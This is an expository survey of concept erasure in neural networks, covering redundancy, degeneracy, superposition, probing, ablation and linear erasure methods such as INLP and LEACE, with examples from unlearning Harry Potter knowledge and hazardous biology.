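# Redundant encoding and the limits of concept erasure in neural networks

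## Background: how networks hold concepts and what it means to remove one

Concept erasure is the deliberate removal of a piece of information, or concept (C), from a trained neural network. The concept may be a property of the input, such as the gender of the person a sentence describes, or a body of knowledge, such as the plot and characters of the Harry Potter novels. Engineers try to remove it by altering either the signals the network computes while it runs or the network itself. Erasure fully succeeds if afterwards nobody can read the concept out of the network and the network cannot use it. However, similar parts of a network often hold the same information (redundancy), and structurally different parts can often produce the same output (degeneracy), so deleting one part may leave the concept readable, usable or quick to relearn.

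Work on concept erasure grew out of a 2016 effort to remove gender from word vectors, and fairness remains a common motive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that screens résumés by machine and doesn't want gender to affect hiring. Researchers also use erasure to test what a network relies on. If they delete gender from its internal signals and its grammar then fails, it was relying on gender. Privacy and copyright are another motive, because language models memorise parts of their training text, as *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out. The hardest case is dangerous knowledge, such as biology that would help someone build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) stresses that once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can modify it however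 they like. Removing weapons knowledge therefore has to withstand an opponent who has the whole model and can retrain it, while erasing gender for résumé screening only has to work against the classifier that ranks the candidates.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, and a large language model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for each input. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces the error on some examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with far less data and a narrower aim.

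Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in a table that is itself part of the weights. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, set out this running sum, which the field calls the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step that they also leave out, it has the form

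Xₙ = X₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here X₀ is the embedding, Xₙ is the token's representation after layer n, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the two halves of layer k.

The first half, aₖ, comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other tokens are to the current one and copies a weighted mixture of information from them. The second half, mₖ, comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that heads carry information from token to token, while MLP layers process what has arrived at a single token. Much factual recall seems to happen in the MLP layers, so most methods for removing knowledge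 edit those.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The same concept can therefore be present at many depths at once. A concept deleted after layer 10 can also return at layer 15 if the stream still contains enough information for that layer to write it again.

### Directions, probes and ablations

A representation X made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space if moving along one fixed line changes the concept and little else. Gender is the textbook example. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding a single gender vector turns masculine words into their feminine counterparts. When a concept is a direction, the dot product of X with that direction measures how strongly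 the concept is present.

Researchers dispute how general this pattern is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many concepts for which experimenters have found directions, including sentiment, political outlook and the latitude of places. It also lists exceptions, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Results vary even in the textbook case, word analogies. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of them in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey concludes that the hypothesis means something definite only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. More important for erasure, Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that controls a concept does not show that it is the only one.

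The usual tool for finding such a direction is a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict C from X while the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes w·X + b, where w is a learned direction and b a constant, and classifies X by the result. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the concept is decodable at that point in the network, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the experimenter may have described the concept in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues recall an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead.

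Probes can also appear to find a concept that is not there, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can fit accidental patterns in the data. The standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, an experimenter has to intervene. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces the output of some component, such as one attention head, with zero, with its average over many inputs or with its value on a different input, and then measures how the final output changes. There is no retraining. Amnesic probing applies the same idea to a concept. It takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts it from the representation:

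X' = X − ((w·X) / (w·w)) w

Suppose X = (3, 5, 3) and the probe finds the direction w = (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction gives X' = (0, 5, 3). If the model now makes gender errors, it was using that direction. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues note, redundant representations or alternative pathways may have preserved the behaviour. In this example, the third number may also have tracked gender, in which case the edit left a perfect copy in place. The method is therefore least informative about concepts that a network holds in several places.

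### Representation, weights and behaviour

"Removing Harry Potter from a language model" can mean at least three things: that the representation at some layer no longer carries the information, that the weights no longer store it, or that the model no longer produces it. Experiments have found almost every combination in which some of these are true and others are not.

The best-known attempt targeted behaviour. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B on text in which generic material replaced everything specific to the novels. They judged the result by its outputs. Another language model graded how much familiarity with the novels its continuations of Potter-themed prompts showed, and they checked that words like "magic" no longer had a high probability after a cue such as "Harry Potter studies". The fine-tuned model's familiarity score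 was 77% lower than the original's. They found some leaks, which they put at the level of a Wikipedia article, and released the model so that others could attack it.

Lynch and colleagues gave the edited model trivia questions with two possible answers and trained linear probes on its activations to pick out the correct one. On the easy questions, the probes did as well as they did on the original model. The model's representations therefore still encoded information about the novels, even though the novels had largely disappeared from its prose. The change in behaviour was also uneven, since the edited model scored higher than the original on short-answer trivia. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning trained the model to avoid Potter-specific vocabulary when it continues a story, and that the Familiarity score measures little else.

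That experiment used a small model and an early method, but the same pattern appears with newer ones. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased eighteen concepts, including Harry Potter, from two more recent models and tested the same facts with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. One of the methods, CRISP, fine-tunes a model to weaken internal features that respond to text about the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut accuracy on open-ended questions from 52.3% to 2.1%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 73.3% to 32.9%, still above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could sometimes recognise facts it had almost stopped producing.

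Outputs alone therefore cannot distinguish suppression, which hides a concept but leaves its internal trace, from deletion, which removes the trace. Hong et al. (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for the trace in the weights of two open models. They located "concept vectors", portions of the weights that encode particular concepts, and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly kept them from taking effect while the model ran. When Hong et al. ablated the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge.

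Removing a concept by editing weights also requires knowing which weights to edit. Suslik and colleagues left the MLP layers alone and edited only the embeddings of tokens tied to each concept, at most 174 per concept in Llama-3.1-8B. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 84.4% to 45.8%. Random noise of the same size on the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%, so the effect depends on what the edit subtracts. This doesn't show that the embeddings store the facts. The embedding of "Hogwarts" might instead serve as a key for retrieving facts from later layers, and damaging it would block that retrieval. In either case, a method that treats the MLP layers as the only site of knowledge leaves intact part of what the model uses to recall the concept.

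Success at the level of a representation guarantees even less about the other two levels. Suppose an engineer subtracts a Harry Potter direction after layer 10 every time the model runs. The weights don't change, so anyone who switches the subtraction off gets the original model back. Even with the subtraction on, the later layers keep what they learned in training, and if the edited stream shows that the text is about a school for wizards, they can supply the rest. The edited representation may also still contain the concept in a form that no linear probe detects. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that a non-linear classifier can recover what linear erasure has hidden from linear ones. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor can use it to beat a constant guess, but the later layers of a transformer are non-linear and may still be able to use the concept.

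A model whose weights lack some knowledge can still use that knowledge when a prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology. The models never learned the filtered information, an absence about as thorough as any erasure method could achieve, yet they could still use it when it appeared in a prompt. Similarly, a model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels could answer questions about a chapter included in its prompt, and a probe would then presumably find the chapter's contents in its activations. Removing knowledge from the weights therefore does not ensure that a model will stay silent on a subject under all circumstances.

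### Impossible, costly or hard to verify

When a network holds a concept in many places, removing it completely could be impossible, merely difficult, or only hard to verify. Writers on the subject tend to conflate these possibilities, although each requires a different kind of evidence.

It is always possible to remove a concept from a network if nothing else has to be preserved, since setting every weight to zero removes the model's knowledge of Harry Potter along with everything else. Anyone who claims that removal is impossible therefore has to specify what the edit must preserve, such as the model's general competence or its knowledge of other fantasy novels, and then show that no edit can remove the concept while preserving it. This requires a proof, or a very good argument about how concepts share the same weights.

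If removal is difficult but possible, an engineer can find and delete each further copy of the concept, but doing so uses computing time, loses information or damages related knowledge. Experiments can measure these drawbacks, which may be minor for one concept and severe for another.

Even a perfect edit would be hard to verify. If a probe finds no trace of a concept, or the model fails to answer questions about it, an untried probe or prompt might still succeed. In experiments by Suslik and colleagues, the erasure method RMU reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the target concepts to chance, but fine-tuning on a small set of paragraphs about those concepts then raised it to 70%. Some of that rise may come from learning the concepts anew from the paragraphs. To tell how much came from knowledge that survived the erasure, one would need to know how fast a model that never had the concepts learns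 from the same text.

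## Redundancy, degeneracy and superposition

When an engineer deletes a concept from a neural network and still finds it, the network may hold a second copy, use a different mechanism to do the same job, or infer the concept from another attribute. A successful deletion can also damage other information that was stored in the same place. Researchers have names for these situations but use them loosely, especially "redundancy". *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) lists several meanings of the word, including wasted capacity in information theory, fault tolerance in neuroscience and correlated predictors in statistics.

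### Redundancy and degeneracy

In the strict sense, a redundant system has duplicate parts that hold the same information, so any of them can replace any other. In a degenerate system, structurally different parts can produce the same output, but each also does things the others cannot. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates the difference with a boat that has twin engines, which are redundant, and a boat that has sails and oars, which are degenerate. Either boat can keep moving after one failure, but an empty fuel tank stops both engines, while the boat with sails can still be rowed when there is no wind.

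The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy in 2001. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, apply the distinction to the control of movement. They conclude that observing a system in one situation cannot show whether it is redundant or degenerate, because its parts behave alike there in either case. The experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the parts then behave differently. For example, two circuits that drive a crab's stomach worked alike at baseline, behaved differently under one disturbance and remained indistinguishable under another.

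Whether parts count as redundant or degenerate also depends on how finely one describes them. No two neurons in a trained network have exactly the same weights, so anyone who counts every numerical difference will find only degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat face the same problem with nerve cells and judge parts only by their effects on a chosen output. The distinction matters for erasure because redundant copies resemble each other, so a search that finds one has a good chance of finding the rest. A degenerate part may look nothing like the part already deleted, and deleting it also removes any other functions it performs.

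The fairness literature uses the related term "redundant encodings" for attributes that predict a protected attribute. In a 2016 paper on fair classification, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro argued that, because of these encodings, withholding the protected attribute from a model is not enough. A hiring model that never sees an applicant's gender may infer it from a women's college or a sports team. This redundancy comes from the world that produced the data, so the network need not have stored gender twice. An engineer who wants to make gender unreadable also has to remove part of the information about colleges and sports.

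### A copied bit and a product of signs

The mutual information I(C; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about C. If C is the result of a fair coin toss, a representation X that completely reveals C carries one bit of information about it.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two units, X₁ and X₂, carry about C into four parts, none of which can be negative:

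I(C; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant part, which either unit provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the parts unique to each unit. S is the synergy, which appears only when a reader has both units. It follows that I(C; X₁) = R + U₁ and I(C; X₂) = R + U₂. These are three equations for four unknowns, so Williams and Beer add a definition of R. For each possible value c of the concept, they work out how much each unit reveals about that value, keep the smaller amount, and average over the values:

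R = Σ p(c) · min[ I(C = c; X₁), I(C = c; X₂) ]

In the first case, the network copies a fair coin toss into both units, so X₁ = X₂ = C. Each unit alone gives one bit about C, and the pair gives no more, so R = 1 and the other parts are zero.

In the second case, two independent fair coins set X₁ and X₂ to +1 or −1, and the concept is their product, C = X₁X₂. Knowing only one unit leaves C equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each unit alone gives zero bits about C. Together, the units determine C, so S = 1 and the other parts are zero.

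| | Copied bit | Product of signs |
|---|---|---|
| Information in X₁ alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in X₂ alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Left after deleting X₁ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Left after deleting X₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Left after deleting both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the copied bit, deleting either component alone loses no information, but deleting both loses a full bit, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. With the product, deleting either component loses one bit and deleting both still loses only one, which is less than the sum. An experimenter can therefore ablate components singly and then together to tell whether one can compensate for the loss of another. If they can, the joint loss will exceed the sum of the separate losses.

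*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the formula for R does not fully capture what redundancy means. If two units each hold the result of an independent coin toss and the concept is the pair of results, the formula gives one bit of redundancy, although neither unit contains any information about the other. This objection does not affect the two cases above, where the three equations and the requirement that no part be negative already fix all four values.

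An older measure, co-information, equals redundancy minus synergy (R − S), as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. It is therefore +1 for the copied bit and −1 for the product. A network that held one concept of each kind would score zero, the same as a network that held neither.

The effect of redundancy also depends on what counts as one deletion. In the earlier example, X = (3, 5, 3), subtracting the direction (1, 0, 0) could leave a copy of gender in the third number. Subtracting the direction (1, 0, 1) instead removes both copies and gives X' = (0, 5, 0). Copies in the same layer and the same linear form therefore do little to obstruct a method that removes directions. Copies can survive in other layers, or in a form that linear methods do not detect, such as the product of signs. Because C is uncorrelated with either unit, a logistic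 regression on both units has weights of zero, even though multiplying the two numbers recovers C perfectly.

### A measure for larger systems

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed measures of redundancy and degeneracy in 1999 that work for any number of parts. They start from an intervention. The experimenter injects random noise into a chosen subset of the system and measures the mutual information between that subset and the output O. Since the noise came from outside, any matching change in the output must have come through that subset. In the form that Paclet and Duprat give, with I* for mutual information under this noise and n for the number of elements, the measures are:

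Redundancy = Σᵢ I*(Xᵢ; O) − I*(X; O)

Degeneracy = Σₖ [ mean of I* over subsets of size k − (k/n) · I*(X; O) ]

Redundancy is the sum of the information each element supplies separately, minus the information the whole system supplies. Degeneracy is measured against a system in which subsets supply information in proportion to their size, so that half the elements supply half the information. Degeneracy is high if small subsets supply more than their proportional share.

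The formula can give exact copies a positive degeneracy score, although Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate. With the values for the copied bit and C as the output, redundancy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and degeneracy is (1 − ½) + (1 − 1) = ½ bit. For the product of signs, the scores are −1 and −½. A positive degeneracy score therefore shows that the parts' contributions overlap, but distinguishing copies from different parts that do the same job, such as sails and oars, still requires testing them under new conditions.

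### Distributed representation and superposition

Geoffrey Hinton's work in the 1980s popularised distributed representations, another way of spreading information out. Each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts, whereas a local code gives each concept its own unit. Three on-off units can represent three concepts in a local code but eight as patterns.

Spreading a concept over many units does not by itself create a backup. If three binary units use all eight of their possible patterns, deleting one unit merges the patterns into four indistinguishable pairs, and the network can represent only two bits instead of three. A distributed code has spare capacity only if it uses fewer patterns than its units allow.

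Superposition is the more specific hypothesis that a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so additional features have to overlap with others. The overlap causes little interference if features are rarely active at the same time.

The smallest interesting example has three features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a triangle:

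v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check whether feature 1 is active, the network takes the dot product of X with v₁. The result is 1 if only feature 1 is active and −0.5 if only one other feature is active, so a threshold separates the two cases.

Suppose an engineer erases feature 1 by subtracting its direction. Its vector becomes (0, 0), and the vectors of the other two features shrink to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), which are exactly opposite. Before the edit, a representation with both of these features active was (−1, 0), which differed from a representation with neither. After the edit, their vectors cancel, so feature 1 is completely erased, but the presence of both other features can no longer be distinguished from the absence of both.

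### Evidence that trained networks hold spare copies

The most direct evidence concerns single facts. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as the dominant variant of COVID-19 in the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. They started with "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that respond consistently to a given fact, grouped them by the strength of the connections between them, and kept only the groups that could each produce the right answer alone. They call the remaining groups, taken together, a set of degenerate knowledge neurons because they think each group also helps store other facts.

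They then suppressed the groups one after another. The probability of the correct answer fell by less than 20% while one group remained active, and by roughly 40 to 60% once all were suppressed. *The Da Vinci Code of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that for GPT-2 facts with exactly two groups, suppressing one lowered the probability by 7.9% on average and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. As with the copied bit, the joint damage far exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

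The selection procedure accounts for part of this result, since it kept only groups that could express the fact alone. When the researchers used standard clustering methods to form the groups, the jump was much smaller or absent. The experiment also tests only what the groups have in common, so it shows that they back each other up but not that they differ in other ways, as degeneracy requires. The answer kept around half its probability after full suppression, so the model probably holds some of the fact outside the groups the method found.

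In an experiment relevant to relearning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on changed versions of the facts and recorded which neurons' weights moved most. In GPT-2, these neurons overlapped 80% with the degenerate knowledge neurons, compared with 61% for knowledge neurons in general and 3% for randomly chosen neurons. New versions of a fact seem to be stored largely in the same neurons as the old version.

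Whole layers can also be highly redundant. Doimo and colleagues (2022), cited by Bi and colleagues, found that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compared the activity of randomly chosen neurons in a layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, with that of the whole layer. In a version trained to resist deliberately misleading images, a random 10% of the neurons reached a similarity above 90%. In a second test, linear probes were trained on such subsets to perform new classification tasks. Their performance varied greatly with how the network had been trained, and also with the task.

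Such a layer does not have to contain exact copies. If the activity of a thousand neurons varies along only fifty directions, almost any fifty of the neurons determine the rest. Deleting individual neurons will hardly ever remove a concept, but deleting the right direction may. The similarity score gives most weight to directions in which activity varies a lot, so a concept that causes only small variations could disappear from a subset without lowering the score much.

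The weights also contain surplus, though it may not belong to any particular neuron. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks of varying width to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. For each student, they computed which combined changes to the weights altered its outputs most. They then rebuilt the student from only the most influential of these directions and counted how many it needed to perform well. Each added neuron, with its 21 weights, raised the count by 10.8 directions while students were narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width.

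Three standard methods for pruning weights or neurons did not find this surplus, and the number of weights they had to keep kept growing. The spare capacity apparently lies in combinations of weights across the whole network, so a student network can have plenty of it even if it needs every neuron. Letting the output layer readjust closed much of the gap, but on a handwritten-digit task the count still rose with width. The networks are tiny, and the study does not measure how many places hold a given concept. "Degeneracy" here means that many weight settings compute nearly the same function.

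A fourth line of evidence comes from Geneformer, a transformer that biologists use to analyse gene activity in single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) decomposed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. He ablated features at layer 5 singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the changes at layer 17 in 200 cells. Ablating a pair had 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating its features separately, and ablating a triplet had 0.59 times. Of 5,000 measured responses to triplet ablation, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and seven were larger.

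Kendiukhov takes these figures as evidence of massive redundancy, but the two small cases suggest a different reading. If the features backed each other up, single ablations would do little and joint ablations would do more than the sum, as with the degenerate knowledge neurons. Geneformer shows the reverse, as would be expected if several features contribute to the same downstream computation and removing any one of them already disrupts it. The same numbers would also result if the downstream response could not change beyond a certain point. Seven of the eight triplets came from a single biological pathway, where overlap is most likely, yet the one mixed triplet had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others. The experiment shows that the effects of these features overlap, but not whether one feature can replace another.

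### Evidence that individual neurons are clean

Superposition became the leading explanation for why many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks do give unrelated concepts overlapping representations, removing one concept will often damage another.

Work from 2026 challenges this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that he and others had misread the classic examples of superposition. In one, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it back out. He now reports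 that no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to gradual extension, as when a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight faint activations are given.

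In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test a related claim in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They too found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

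A larger model can use a smaller share of its neurons on each token and still use more neurons in total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A larger model may therefore give an engineer more places to search for a concept, even if each one is easier to interpret.

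In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an observer could understand how the model recalled it even though the fact had no single location.

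Their findings fit well with those of Chen and colleagues. A neuron with one clear function can still be one of many that support the same fact, and it can also serve unrelated facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

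Specialised neurons can still have overlapping output directions in the residual stream. That model has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular. The late 2026 work weakens the claim that single neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but erasing a direction from the stream can still affect other concepts.

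### Copies and overlap

Storing a concept in many places is a separate problem from storing it in the same place as other information. If ten places hold gender and nothing else, an engineer can delete all ten without harming the model. The difficulty is finding them, which a better search makes easier.

Searching cannot solve the problem of overlap. In the product-of-signs case, suppose X₁ records whether a sentence is a question, X₂ records whether it contains a negation, and the model needs both. Anyone who can read both can multiply their signs to get C, so no edit can hide C and leave X₁ and X₂ fully readable. There is only one copy of C, and a single deletion removes it, but any such deletion also removes something the model needs. Facts in a language model probably present both redundancy and overlap, since many neurons support each fact and some of them, like the one that adds "John",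 also support other facts.

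## Linear erasure: what it guarantees and what it leaves

A single edit can provably remove every linearly encoded copy of a concept from a layer's activations. This guarantee covers only linear readouts of that layer, and it no longer holds if training resumes.

### From repeated projection to a single formula

In 2016, researchers derived a gender direction in word vectors from pairs such as "he" and "she" and deleted it. Others later found that much of the gender information had survived. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore learned from the data which directions to delete. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and deletes the direction it uses. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. One round is rarely enough,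 because several directions can each partly predict the concept.

In a test of INLP on GloVe embeddings of thousands of words with strong male or female associations, a linear classifier initially told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small non-linear network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

Deleting dozens of directions also destroys unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) deleted only the direction between the two class means. This single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

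*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why INLP is inefficient. It treats erasure as a game between an eraser, who may delete k directions, and an opponent, who then fits the best linear predictor to the rest. If the predictor is a linear regression of a single number, the eraser does best by deleting the direction in which X covaries with C. INLP instead deletes the direction of the predictor's weights, which is usually different. The paper has no exact solution for classification, so its method, RLACE, alternately improves the predictor and the projection until neither improves much.

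### The theorem and the edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact solution that covers classification as well. They proved that an edited representation X' is linearly guarded if and only if

Cov(X', C) = 0

In other words, no number in X' may correlate with the concept. If C is a class label, this is equivalent to every class having the same mean:

E[X' | C = c] = E[X'] for every class c

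A linear predictor's average score for a class depends only on the mean of that class. If the class means are equal, the average scores are equal too, and individual scores scatter around them. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually minimise, this scatter can't lower the expected loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well. Conversely, if the class means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss.

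Comparing the class means covers every linear probe at once, which largely removes the concern that an untried linear probe could still recover the concept. This holds only for the kind of data on which the means were computed.

Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that moves the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

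X' = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X])

Reading the formula from right to left gives the steps:

1. Centring subtracts the average representation, E[X].
2. Whitening multiplies the result by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. Afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate.
3. Projection by P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in directions that covary with C. A two-class concept has one such direction, and a concept with k classes has at most k − 1.
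4. Unwhitening, by the matrix W⁺, restores the original scale and correlations.
5. Subtracting the result from X removes the part that covaries with the concept.

An example from the paper shows why whitening helps. Let X₁ and C be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let X₂ = X₁ + C. Only X₂ covaries with C. An ordinary projection sets X₂ to zero, which moves the representation by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which moves it by 1. Both edits erase C, but LEACE keeps the part of X₂ that is independent of C.

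*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the representations are centred and whitened, LEACE reduces to deleting the difference between two class means. That deletion is a standard way to suppress unwanted behaviour in generative models, so the theorem also shows when the practice is optimal.

The choice among linear edits matters most when the layer that uses the edited representation cannot be retrained. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) identifies a case in which different edits lead to the same predictions if the last layer is retrained without a penalty on large weights. When the last layer stays fixed, as is usual for language models, the predictions typically differ.

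Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can damage another concept that shares directions with it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure this overlap by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much less readable another becomes.

### Two noisy copies and a product of signs

Suppose a layer holds two noisy copies of a concept C that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

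X = (C + e₁, C + e₂)

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent of C and of each other, and have mean zero and equal variance. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so X covaries with C only along the direction (1, 1). Whitening rescales this direction but doesn't rotate it, because the noise is equal. LEACE therefore subtracts the average of the two numbers from each of them:

X' = ((e₁ − e₂)/2, (e₂ − e₁)/2)

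The edit removes C from both coordinates. For example, with noise of 0.3 and −0.1, X is (1.3, 0.9) if C = +1 and (−0.7, −1.1) if C = −1, and the edit turns both into (0.2, −0.2). Erasing a thousand copies of C would also take only one deletion, because they would all lie along a single direction.

INLP would also take one round in this example, but only because the two copies are equally noisy. If the second copy has four times the noise variance of the first, the best linear predictor weights the first copy over the second by 4 to 1. Deleting the direction (4, 1) leaves X₁ − 4X₂, which equals −3C plus noise, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything left in the layer. LEACE still deletes a single direction and keeps e₁ − e₂.

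By contrast, LEACE cannot erase C from the product-of-signs encoding, C = X₁X₂. When C = +1, X is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. When C = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the covariance between X and C is already zero, and so is the projection P. LEACE therefore returns X unchanged, and multiplying its two numbers still recovers C. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes linear methods as having guarantees only against linear probes.

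### Readers made of linear parts

Many systems that use edited representations are classifiers that compute a linear score for each possible answer. Some of these classifiers can still use information about the concept even when the representations are linearly guarded.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities. For a concept C, they measure the usable information in X' as

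I_V(X' → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X')

H_V(C) is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a constant prediction can reach, and H_V(C | X') is the lowest that any log-linear model can reach from X'. The representation X' is log-linearly guarded if the difference between these losses is smaller than a chosen ε. A difference of exactly zero matches the condition in the LEACE theorem.

A linear classifier can be accurate even when usable information is low. For example, a single number X' might be 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1 in one class, with the signs reversed in the other. Both means are zero, so X' is linearly guarded, yet guessing the class from the sign of X' is right 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because accuracy is not a convex loss. Ordinary training would not find this rule because cross-entropy heavily penalises the rare large errors, but a linear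 threshold set for another purpose could happen to use it.

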